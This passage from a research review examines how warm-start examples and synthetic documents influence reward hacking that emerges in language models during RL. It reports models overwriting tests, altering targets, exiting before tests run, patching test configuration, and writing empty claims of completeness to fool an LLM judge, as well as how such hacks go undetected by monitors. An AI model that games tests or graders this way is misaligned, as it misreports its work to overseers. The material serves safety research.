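RL also improved individual methods only when the training problems were harder. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran RL on two- to five-step problems instead, the single-method models became slightly worse on longer problems, but the model with both methods improved from 47.0% to 60.0%, mainly by choosing better between them.

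### Gains from partial exposure

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) tests how much earlier training a model needs for RL to extend what it can do. The experiments use 100M-parameter models and artificial word problems whose difficulty is set by the number of arithmetic operations. An answer counts as correct only if every intermediate step is right, which removes most of the concern about lucky guesses.

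Pretraining covered problems with two to ten operations. On problems in this range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Training with RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could occasionally solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 percentage points. RL failed when it started on problems with 17 to 20 operations, because the model almost never earned a reward.

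Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of harder problems within the pretraining range. RL helped most when this share was 20%, raising pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. With much less exposure, the model had learned too little for RL to build on, and with more, it could already do much of what RL would have taught it.

In another experiment, the models saw one setting, such as animals in a zoo, at every level of difficulty during pretraining, but saw a second setting only in problems with two operations. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, the harder skills did not transfer to it during RL. At 1%, they did, even on problems with 20 operations. The exposure needed will depend on the task and the length of training.

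### When knowing the steps is not enough

A model may know all the steps of a solution and still be unable to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) separated the two abilities using operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, with 9 wrapping round to 0. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G.

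Qu first trained three small models on F alone or on F and G separately, then trained some of them on 100 or 300 examples that combined the operations. All received the same RL, which rewarded a solution only if every step was correct. The table gives pass@1 before and after RL.

| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
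| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

All three models could perform F and G almost perfectly after learning them separately, but only Gemma learned to combine them through RL. Before RL, Gemma had failed all 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Qu later found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once, also in 64 attempts each, which could mean as few as six correct answers out of 128,000. Gemma had looked no different from the two Qwen models on the test problems, but those few successes may have been enough for RL to get started.

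The third row shows that testing the steps separately can also be misleading. After 300 combinations, the models still could not perform G on its own, but they could sometimes use it within a longer solution, and RL amplified that ability.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran a similar test with their arithmetic problems. During RL, the model learned to solve chains of three to five problems if SFT had included chains of two, but it made no progress if SFT had included only single problems. Qu's results suggest that it may have failed because it never completed a chain during RL, so there was nothing to reward.

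### Shortcuts that nobody demonstrated

The strongest evidence for new behaviour comes from a string-rewriting task in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The paper pretrained a model to rewrite strings by applying one rule at a time. If the rules allow "ae" to become "c" and "bc" to become "a", the model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". In the RL task, it had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, a limit that applying one rule at a time would exceed on harder problems.

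The pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After RL on only the three easier levels, it could solve problems at the two hardest within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one step, such as reducing "bae" directly to "a". These merged steps became more common than single-rule steps only after about 12,500 rounds of training, so a shorter run could have made it look as if RL only strengthened the original rules.

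The reward depended on the final symbol and the output format, so an answer with an invalid rewrite could still earn it. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which repeatedly trains a model on its own successful answers, and found that rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid rewrites. For example, if two of four answers succeed, and one success and one failure contain the same invalid rewrite, rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the successful answer, including the invalid rewrite. GRPO also learns from the failure, so the two effects on the rewrite roughly cancel. GRPO generally strengthens a step if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures.

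The form of the earlier training also mattered. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared two models whose pretraining included string reductions about equally often. The reductions came in sequence more often for one model, and only that model later developed many merged steps.

A repeat of the test had Qwen3-4B simplify logic circuits. SFT taught the model to remove one gate at a time, which was too slow for larger circuits under a 128-token limit. At the four levels that required shortcuts, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits within 16 attempts, while the SFT model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. All of the RL-trained model's successes used a valid shortcut.

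The model generalized some of what it learned. It correctly simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X on seven of nine circuits, although no demonstration had shown this shortcut and no RL problem had required it. The rule resembles the shortcuts that RL had rewarded, because part of the expression, "Y xor Y", always has the same value. In eleven opportunities, the model never simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X, a rule that doesn't rely on a constant part.

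### Exploits made of familiar steps

These experiments suggest that RL may reach an exploit composed of familiar steps even if no demonstration showed the whole exploit, though this is an inference because they were not designed to study reward hacking. To overwrite a test, for example, a model must open a file, edit it and write a function that returns "True", which are all ordinary programming skills. Removing every hack from the SFT data would leave these skills in place, and a coding model needs them.

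Suppose a model edits the test file in 1% of its answers, and 1% of those edits make the test always pass. The exploit then appears in about one in 10,000 answers, which is easy to miss when testing the model, but a long RL run would sample it many times. GRPO would strengthen the exploit, instead of suppressing it as it does the invalid rewrites, because an overwritten test almost always passes.

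RL may not find an exploit even when the model can already perform each step. Two of Qu's three models could perform both operations but never learned to combine them. RL could also fail to find an exploit that has many steps or requires an unfamiliar idea. In the LeetCode runs of Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B learned to replace the tests without any demonstrations from the researchers, which is consistent with composition. But Qwen3-4B's pretraining data are not public, and they may have described the complete exploit.

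## Experiments that changed the demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Researchers can test a warm-start's effect directly by changing its examples and then running the same RL. In one such experiment, the examples determined whether an exploit became dominant. In another, the exploit became dominant regardless of the examples, which affected only whether the model's outputs disclosed it.

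### Hacks that passed the filter

In *Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic puzzle with a test that the model can overwrite, the model is prompted to return edited versions of both files and told that only a passing test earns reward. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from a teacher model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The teacher occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct expression, for example by making the test always return "True". They kept every solution that passed the test, which left 15,599 examples, including 187 hacks (about 1.2%).

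Khalifa and colleagues first ran GRPO without SFT on eight instruction-tuned models with three to eight billion parameters. Two learned to hack. The researchers then trained the other six on the teacher's solutions for five passes and ran RL on 4,000 new problems.

| Model | Hacking after RL alone | Hacking after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | did not take hold | 96% in the final evaluation |
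| Qwen3-8B | did not take hold | peaked at 80–90% during training |
| Qwen3-4B | did not take hold | took hold, but more slowly |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | did not take hold | under 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | did not take hold | under 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | did not take hold | near zero |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 60% | not part of this comparison |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | took hold | not part of this comparison |

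All six models almost never hacked right after SFT, so a quick check before RL would have found few hacks. But RL needs only a few hacks to start reinforcing them. If a model hacked at the teacher's rate of 1.2%, a batch of 32 problems with eight answers each would contain about three hacks.

The teacher cheated on problems it could not solve, which may have helped the exploit spread. A student that learns to do the same will hack mostly in groups where few other answers pass, which is where GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly. As hacking took over in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, their true reward fell, so they stopped solving some puzzles they could previously solve honestly. In the two models that hacked without SFT, true reward levelled off instead.

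### Separating the hacks from the fine-tuning

SFT on 15,599 examples teaches a format, a style of reasoning and a lot of arithmetic as well as hacks, so comparing RL alone with SFT followed by RL does not show that the hacks caused the difference. The necessary control is SFT on honest examples only, which Khalifa and colleagues ran for Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero through RL, and the true reward reached about 0.78. For this model, then, the hacks in the SFT data caused the nearly universal hacking.

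The other five models had no such control, so although their results fit the same explanation, SFT itself could have contributed. Differences between the models are even harder to interpret because Khalifa and colleagues trained the 7B and 8B models with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights, but updated all the weights of the smaller models. The smaller models' resistance could therefore reflect the training method as well as their size. Size cannot explain Llama-3.1-8B's resistance, since Qwen3-8B is just as large.

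Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the smaller models had seen too few hacks by building SFT sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Hacking then emerged reliably during RL, even with the 5% set, which had 100 hacks compared with the original 187. The share of hacks therefore seems to matter more than their number. They contrast this with earlier research on data poisoning, where a roughly constant number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of dataset size.

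The 100 hacks may also have had more effect than the 187 because they came with only 1,900 honest examples, compared with about 15,400. The models may therefore have begun RL worse at the puzzle, so fewer correct answers would have competed with each hack. Running SFT on the same small models with 2,000 honest examples would help separate the two explanations.

The share of hacks in the demonstrations also doesn't determine by itself whether RL amplifies them. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiments, demonstrations of wrong answers that the grader accepted made up 3% of the SFT target in every condition, but RL still suppressed those answers when each worked on only one problem. In *Countdown-Code*, overwriting the test works on every puzzle, so learning shared across puzzles would tend to strengthen it.

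### The form of the exploit

Khalifa and colleagues examined in detail the hacks of Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained with SFT and RL, and Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through RL alone. The table gives results when each model always chose its most probable next token.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT and RL | Qwen2.5-3B, RL alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that hack | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Hacks that change the test file | 100% | 0% |
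| Hacks that change the target | 0% | 100% |
| Hacks that change the given numbers | 0% | 6.8% |

In one puzzle, both models had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The 7B model tried a few combinations, then rewrote the test to accept anything and submitted an empty expression. The 3B model reached 175 with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target to 175. Neither model found a correct solution, such as 83 − 96/6 − 10.

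The 7B model's exploit matches one the teacher had demonstrated, which suggests SFT determined which exploit RL amplified. The models also differ in size, so the comparison is only suggestive. It would be stronger if the same model had learned to hack both with and without SFT.

Sampling also hints at a learned routine. When the models sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the 7B model's hack rate dropped to 85.0%, while the 3B model's barely changed, at 60.0%. Khalifa and colleagues think SFT followed by RL had narrowed the 7B model to a single form of response.

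### Transfer to other coding tasks

The habit carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Another language model judged whether each program exploited the visible tests, for example by returning hard-coded values. After RL, about 40% of the Qwen3-8B programs that passed the visible tests were judged to be hacks. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the figure was between 12% and 17%. On harder LeetCode problems, the highest rate was 14%, for Qwen2.5-7B.

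The exploits suited the new task. When asked for the largest divisor of a number, one model returned 1 every time because both visible tests expected 1. The models had therefore learned something broader from the training than how to edit a Countdown test so that it returns "True".

Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked on Countdown, but among its HumanEval programs that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones, the share judged to be hacks rose from zero to 56% after SFT, then fell to 41% after RL. A model can therefore look safe on its training task and still have picked up a tendency to cheat on other tasks. These percentages may be based on few programs, so they could be unstable. The judge was also imperfect, agreeing with human annotators on 75–97% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

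### Changing RL instead of the examples

A developer who cannot find every hack in an SFT set might try to stop RL from amplifying those that remain. Khalifa and colleagues tried prompts that forbade editing the test, reward penalties for hacks, and inoculation prompting. Larger penalties during training also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's hacking on HumanEval and LeetCode. But penalising an exploit requires a way to detect it, which the developer could also have used to filter the SFT data.

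In inoculation prompting, developers add a sentence to the training prompt describing the loophole and how to use it, then remove the sentence when they use the model. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never once the sentence was gone, because RL had tied the exploit to the description in the prompt. The method doesn't reduce hacking during training, so the model still learns to cheat instead of learning arithmetic.

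### Examples written to please a grader

The hacks in *Countdown-Code* are complete acts that a program can detect. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, describe a subtler problem, in which a way of writing became an exploit. They trained models to answer open-ended questions in health and science. A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. If gⱼ is 1 when the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is that criterion's weight, the reward is

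Σ wⱼgⱼ / (sum of the positive weights).

For a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, three of the criteria carry 10, 9 and 4 points. If these were the only criteria, an answer that met the first two would score 19/23, or about 0.83. The judge returned only true or false for each criterion and did not have to cite evidence.

The experiment compared two warm-starts with the same teacher, usually Qwen2.5-32B, which could see the rubric. For SFT, the teacher wrote complete answers and the student learned to reproduce them. The teacher's instructions were to maximise the rubric score without mentioning the rubric or the scoring. For on-policy distillation, the student wrote the answers without seeing the rubric, and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for each next token. With x for the question, r for the rubric and y₍<t₎ for the tokens the student had written before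 position t, training minimised

Σₜ KL(π_teacher(· | x, r, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_student(· | x, y₍<t₎)).

After either warm-start, the student went through the same kind of RL with the rubric reward.

On RubricHub Science, a set of scientific and technical questions, the model that began with SFT increasingly described its answers as complete and correct instead of giving complete and correct answers. When asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, it wrote that a combinatorial count "is first presented" and the final distribution "is derived", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. It received a perfect score without giving a derivation. The model that began with on-policy distillation gave formulas and scored 0.648.

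Wang and colleagues searched for such claims by matching keywords and phrases. They then had Qwen3-32B regrade the flagged answers, this time requiring it to quote each answer as evidence and give no credit for claims alone.

| After 600 steps of RL | Answers flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began with SFT | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| Began with on-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

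The drop in score is better evidence of hacking than the flag, because it shows that the judge had given credit for content it could not find when prompted to quote it. Good answers can also be flagged, since they too may include a statement that they are complete. The method would have missed exploits without the telltale phrases, because unflagged answers kept their original scores.

By step 600, all eight answers to a question received full rubric credit in 41.2% of the SFT model's groups. In those groups, an answer with a real derivation could no longer score higher than one that only claimed to have given a derivation.

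The results were milder with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, which graded every answer to a set of held-out questions. Like Qwen3-32B in the regrading, it had to look for supporting evidence. The table shows its average scores on RubricHub Science.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 0.620 | 0.651 |
| SFT alone | 0.606 | 0.682 |
| On-policy distillation alone | 0.642 | 0.705 |
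| SFT, then RL | 0.682 | 0.815 |
| On-policy distillation, then RL | 0.735 | 0.829 |

By this measure, the 7B models with different warm-starts ended only 0.014 apart, and SFT followed by RL still beat RL alone. The regraded scores come from training answers and a different judge, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The regrading is strong evidence that the SFT model had learned to exploit its training judge, but it is less certain how much worse the model's answers had become.

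### Where the empty claims came from

Wang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's answers contained some claims of compliance alongside their real content. SFT would have taught the student both, and RL would then have amplified the claims because the judge wrongly treated them as evidence. On-policy distillation never trains the student to reproduce a whole teacher answer, which could explain why the student picked up few of the claims.

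A second run supports the idea that the examples shaped the exploit. The teacher was told to write a complete answer using the rubric, but was not told to maximise a score. After SFT and RL, the student wrote outlines that told the reader what a good answer should include. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it advised the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, and it received all 30 points. After 896 steps, a rule for detecting lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of answers, and regrading cut the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The milder instruction to the teacher had led to a different exploit rather than to honest answers.

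Wang and colleagues give no hack rate for RL without a warm-start, so neither run shows that SFT made hacking more common than it would have been with RL alone. If RL alone also led to empty claims, SFT only failed to prevent a problem that on-policy distillation did prevent. The experiment also lacks a run with SFT on the same answers with the claims removed, like the honest-only control in *Countdown-Code*. Without that run, the effect of the claims in the examples can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the two warm-starts, such as who wrote the text and whether the student learned from one token or from a full set of probabilities.

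On-policy distillation can also fail in its own ways. In one experiment in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student based on Qwen3-4B occasionally wrote repetitive, low-quality answers that scored highly under the teacher's probabilities. Distillation made these rare answers common until training collapsed, and larger teachers from the same family led to a similar failure. Warming up the student first avoided the collapse. A teacher's probabilities can thus act as a flawed reward, and what distillation amplifies then depends on the student's starting policy, much as in RL.

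### Higher entropy as a possible explanation

Wang and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with SFT as warm-starts for Qwen2.5-3B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The two models had similar rubric scores before RL, but RL improved the distilled model more, and longer SFT tended to reduce the gains from RL further. The distilled model had higher token entropy, which might explain these results, since more varied answers give RL more to choose from.

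Another experiment suggests that entropy is not the whole explanation, because raising it did not increase the reward after RL, at least over the range tested. Wang and colleagues made the teacher's examples more varied by raising its sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and letting it use less likely tokens. After SFT on these examples, the student had higher entropy than the one trained on the standard examples, but still lower than the distilled model. After 200 steps of RL, its training reward was 0.709, compared with 0.711 for the student trained on the standard examples and 0.776 for the distilled model.

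The examples' rubric scores made little difference either. Wang and colleagues had the teacher write eight answers to each of 4,500 medical questions and trained students on the four highest-scoring, the four lowest-scoring or four random answers to each question. After 300 steps of RL, the students trained on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers had similar average scores. Keeping only the highest-scoring answers may therefore do little to raise the final score, and it cannot remove an exploit that the score rewards.

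None of these entropy experiments measured hacking. The empty claims appeared on science questions, but the entropy comparisons used medical questions, so it is unknown whether low entropy contributed to the claims.

### Teaching a model to admit the exploit

A warm-start can also prepare a model in case RL teaches it to hack. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make hacking visible rather than prevent it. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. One cue was a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was a snippet of code that appeared to check for it.

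Verbalization fine-tuning begins by finding questions on which the model changes its answer to match a cue without mentioning it. Another language model then takes the reasoning the model wrote without the cue and edits it as little as possible so that it acknowledges the cue and ends with the cued answer. Where the cue did not change the answer, the example keeps the model's normal reasoning. SFT used two kinds of cue, and the main results cover five others.

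For comparison, Turpin and colleagues gave a second copy of the model a debiasing warm-start, which taught it to reason as if the cue were absent. A third copy had no extra SFT. All three then went through RL on a mixture in which 90% of the questions had a cue. On those questions, only the wrong answer that the cue pointed to earned a reward.

| Warm-start | Follows the cue after RL | Admits the cue's influence after RL | Undetected hacks after RL |
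|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | 11% | 88% |
| Debiasing | over 99% | 1% | 99% |
| Verbalization | over 99% | 94% | 6% |

An undetected hack is an answer that follows the cue without admitting it. Its rate is the share of answers that the cue influences multiplied by the share of those answers that do not admit it. Verbalization training cut this rate from 88% to 6%. The entire reduction came from disclosure, since all three models hacked almost all the time. Before RL, verbalization training had made the model slightly more likely to follow cues.

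The debiasing result is evidence on whether the starting policy affects the speed or the outcome of RL. SFT had made the model less sensitive to cues, yet after RL it followed them as often as the other models did. Correct answers to cued questions earned no reward, so RL favored the exploit however common honest answers were at the start. These questions correspond to the problems in the theory that a model cannot solve honestly, where only a very strong KL penalty keeps a hack rare. The penalty weight in this experiment was 0.001.

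Disclosure behaved differently, because a hack earned the same reward whether or not the model admitted it. Before RL, the model admitted the cue's influence 8% of the time without the extra SFT and 43% of the time with it. RL raised these shares to 11% and 94%. The exponential tilt would keep the ratio of admitted to silent hacks fixed on each question, so it can't easily account for the jump from 43% to 94%. A likely reason is that the model reaches the cued answer more often when its reasoning mentions the cue. Admissions would then be more common among successes than failures, and GRPO would reinforce them even though they earned no extra reward.

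The verbalization model also admitted to using cues that RL had not rewarded. In a separate test on such cues, undetected hacks made up 15% of its answers, compared with 63% with no extra SFT and 66% with debiasing.

### How informative the admissions are

If a model always claimed to follow the cue, it would admit every hack, but a monitor couldn't use its claims to tell which answers were hacks. Turpin and colleagues therefore measured how often the model correctly made no such claim when the cue had no effect. They averaged this rate with how often it admitted following the cue when the cue did have an effect, so a score of 50% is no better than chance. The verbalization model scored 68% before RL and as much as 77% during it, but only 57% near the end, when it mentioned the cue almost every time.

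The admissions also became less specific. Before RL, the model often named both the cued answer and the one it would otherwise have given. Afterwards it tended to say only that it had noticed a hint. On questions without a cue, it sometimes claimed to be biased towards an option, which would trigger false alarms in a monitoring system. Turpin and colleagues expect less of this where hacks and honest answers are more evenly mixed, but did not test such a mixture.

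They also warn that the method could make some hacks more common. The model could follow these cues without any written reasoning, so teaching it to discuss them gave it no new ability. But a complex exploit may require the model to reason about it first, so examples that discuss exploits could lead a model to find some that it would have missed. The method would then raise the starting policy's probability of using the exploit as well as its probability of admitting it.

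### The same exploits in two families of models

How far a model generalises from demonstrated exploits depends on the model as well as the examples. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed test, and each problem contains a disguised hint about the flaw. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the kinds and tested them on the other 13.

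| After fine-tuning | GPT-OSS-20b | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits found when told to look for them | about 35% | about 35% |
| Exploits used without being told | about 25% | under 5% |

The two models had learned to find new exploits about equally well, but only GPT-OSS-20b used them readily without being asked. Testing only whether the models could find exploits would have missed this difference in inclination. In the later study that estimated rare hack rates, EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS-20b on a larger set of problems. The model's hack rate on kinds of exploit absent from the training examples rose from 0.03% to 61%.

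EleutherAI had first tried to produce hacking by RL alone, mainly with the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3. Unless the prompt asked for exploits, these models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. The researchers suspect that Qwen3 models do not easily generalize hacking from one problem to another. They did not run RL on the fine-tuned models, so the experiment shows how SFT changes the starting policy but not how RL would then have changed it.

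Other results suggest that the Qwen3 family is not generally resistant to hacking. Qwen3-4B learned to replace the tests in all of Wong and colleagues' runs on their standard LeetCode problems, and Qwen3-8B hacked heavily in *Countdown-Code* after SFT. In both cases, one exploit worked on every problem. EleutherAI's problems have 26 kinds of flaw, so each exploit works on only a small fraction of them. According to Li and colleagues' theory, RL tends to suppress such exploits. That could explain the slow learning under RL, but not the gap between the two families after SFT.

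The examples themselves may also matter. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and two Qwen3 models on over a thousand examples of hacking in small, low-stakes tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then hacked in new settings. Qwen3-32B did not learn a general tendency to hack from EleutherAI's 371 coding examples, but it might from more examples covering more kinds of task.

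### An act, a style and an admission

The three experiments that ran RL after the changed warm-start taught different things, and the reward determined how much each could matter.

| Experiment | What the examples taught | Could honest work earn full reward? | Difference after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | an act: overwriting the test | yes | whether hacking took over, at least in Qwen2.5-7B |
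| Wang and colleagues | a style: writing for the grader | yes, but empty claims could too | empty claims or outlines after SFT, few after distillation |
| Turpin and colleagues | an admission: naming the cue | no, on questions with a cue | disclosure, but not hacking |

In *Countdown-Code*, honest solutions received the same reward as hacks, so a modest change in the starting policy could determine which of them spread. When training rewarded only the cued answer, neither teaching the model to ignore cues nor teaching it to admit them reduced hacking. A warm-start without hacks therefore protects most on tasks where the model can already get the reward honestly.

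The three kinds of example also differ in how easily a developer could find them in an SFT set. A program can detect an overwritten test by comparing files, as Khalifa and colleagues did. A sentence that calls an answer complete is harmless in a good answer and becomes an exploit only when a judge rewards it without the content. Removing it in advance would require knowing what the judge will mistake for evidence, and in the run with the milder teacher prompt the weakness turned out to be a different one. (Documents that only describe hacking, with no demonstration to filter, can also change later behaviour.)

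Nobody has yet combined the conditions of these experiments. One could test Turpin and colleagues' warning by training a model to admit exploits and then running RL on a task like *Countdown-Code*, where honest solutions also earn the reward. If hacking took over more often than after ordinary SFT, training the model to admit exploits would have made it hack more.

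## Experiments that taught exploits through documents

Even if a developer deletes the hacks from a warm-start's examples, a model can still learn about an exploit from text that only describes it, such as an article about cheating by coding agents or the manual for a testing tool. Researchers imitate this with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on thousands of generated articles, papers and posts that all convey certain facts. Hacking demonstrations teach a model that an exploit exists and also give it practice in using it. Documents can teach a model about the exploit without that practice, so researchers can use them to separate what a model knows from what it is inclined to do.

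Two studies trained a total of eight open models on documents about exploits, then with SFT, and then with RL. Six of the eight learned to hack, even though the SFT used ordinary instruction data.

### Seventy thousand documents about three exploits

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated an Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used open models because outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training. Their coding tasks had three loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a configuration file that made the testing tool report failures as passes.

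Training had three stages:

1. The models read about 70,000 generated documents describing the exploits, for two passes and about 150 million tokens. The documents neither stressed nor played down any link between hacking and bad intentions.
2. The models then had a short supervised warm-start on 100,000 ordinary instruction examples, which taught them the chat format and how to call tools.
3. RL followed on competitive programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Passing the tests earned 4 points and putting the reasoning in the right format earned 1. The prompt did not mention the exploits, and there was no KL penalty.

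Two of the models were the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, without any post-training. The other two were GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b, which OpenAI had already post-trained. Each model had two RL runs with different random seeds.

The documents taught the models about the exploits but made them barely more inclined to use them. When Golechha and colleagues asked general questions about reward hacking, the models named one of the three exploits in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% for models that had not read the documents. On coding problems with no hints, the models hacked extremely rarely before RL, while the versions without documents never did. When the prompt described the exploits, the GPT-OSS models hacked more than their versions without documents, but the Olmo models did not.

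During RL, both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did. To get the Olmo models to hack, Golechha and colleagues had to increase the group size and loosen the limit on how much an update can gain from making a token more probable, which lets rare tokens become common faster. The same documents might have seemed harmless with the settings that had worked when the prompt described the exploits.

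### Why GPT-OSS did not learn to hack

The GPT-OSS models had learned to behave as assistants before they read the documents, while the Olmo models learned this afterwards. OpenAI's training may have made the exploits too rare for RL to sample, even in models that could name them. Results with other prompts fit this explanation: in separate runs without documents, the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, and all four models learned to hack at most of the penalty weights tested. A configuration mistake combined the documents with those prompts in another set of runs, and all four models learned to hack there too. The 120b model was the least consistent.

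*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that GPT-OSS is resistant. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding environments with loopholes. Both models reliably learned to hack, and they also hacked in new environments. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The failure in the AISI runs therefore probably depended on the recipe and the tasks. Those runs also used only two seeds per model, which is too few to show that the failure would happen every time.

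The AISI runs also don't show how much the documents contributed to hacking in Olmo. The comparison runs had the loopholes closed, so they help test whether hacking causes other misbehaviour, but not whether Olmo would have found the open loopholes without reading about them.

### Runs with only the documents or only RL

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* provides the missing comparison for two other models. Meta's researchers trained them on 49,152 documents about the same three exploits, then ran SFT on 50,000 ordinary conversations, excluding any that contained the phrase "reward hack" or code associated with the exploits. Next came 500 steps of GRPO with groups of 32 and a penalty weight β of 0.01. A program counted as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the flawed tests and failed a stricter check that the exploits could not bypass.

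All four models learned to hack. Versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B trained with only the documents or only RL rarely passed even the flawed tests. This is the best evidence that documents can determine whether a model finds an exploit during an RL run of a given length. A stricter control would have used documents on an unrelated subject, since training on millions of tokens of generated text may change a model in other ways.

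The screened conversations did not undo what the documents had taught. Removing every hack from the SFT set would therefore not have stopped the model from learning to hack, because the knowledge came from an earlier stage. The exploit that spread differed between models. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly exited before the tests, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added the configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B adopted early exits later and used them less. Since the documents and the recipe were the same, these differences must come from the models' earlier training or from chance.

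### Documents that condemn, approve or deny

Meta's documents labeled every exploit as misaligned. The models still learned to use the exploits, so that label was not enough to keep RL from amplifying them.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) instead tried to teach a model that hacking was acceptable, hoping that it would then not become misaligned more broadly after learning to hack. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as a way to help developers find flaws, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. They then ran RL on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution could not pass. The prompt hinted at the exploits.

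Runs with the documents learned to hack faster and more reliably than runs without them, and nearly all were hacking after 10 to 15 steps. But every run that learned to hack ended with a hack rate near 100%, whether or not the model had read the documents. Jose and Stastny attribute the speed to both knowledge of the exploits and the positive framing. The prompt hinted at the exploits in both conditions, so knowledge alone seems less likely to explain the difference.

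A small informal experiment in 2026 tested the effect of training on documents labeled as false. The researcher had a language model add warnings to the beginning and end of each AISI document, stating that its contents were false. Earlier work had found that models tend to absorb a claim even when the surrounding text calls it false. The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B: one trained on the original documents, one on the documents with warnings, and one on neither. Each version had two RL runs on 93 coding problems with incorrect tests.

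Both sets of documents taught the models about the exploits, and both led to more hacking during RL than in the runs without documents, where the models never learned to hack. But the models hacked by writing lookup tables that returned the expected answer for each test, not by using the exploits they had read about. The documents may have taught the more general idea that a program can pass tests without solving the problem.

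Differences in how well the models followed instructions may also explain the result. The prompt asked for no more than five sentences of reasoning, and the model trained without documents spent most of its training learning to be brief and use the required format. The models trained on documents followed this instruction better from the start, so they had more of the run left to find an exploit. If this explains the difference, what the documents said about hacking may have mattered little. A short round of ordinary SFT for all three versions would have made the comparison fairer.

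Two runs per version are also too few to show that negated and original documents have equal effects. Hack rates varied between runs of the same version, and the researcher measured them on only ten held-out problems. In a test of general misalignment before RL, changing the random seed reversed which model scored higher. With one seed, the model that read the negated documents scored 0.147 and the model that read the originals scored 0.062. With a second seed, they scored 0.073 and 0.142.

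### Effects that appear only after RL

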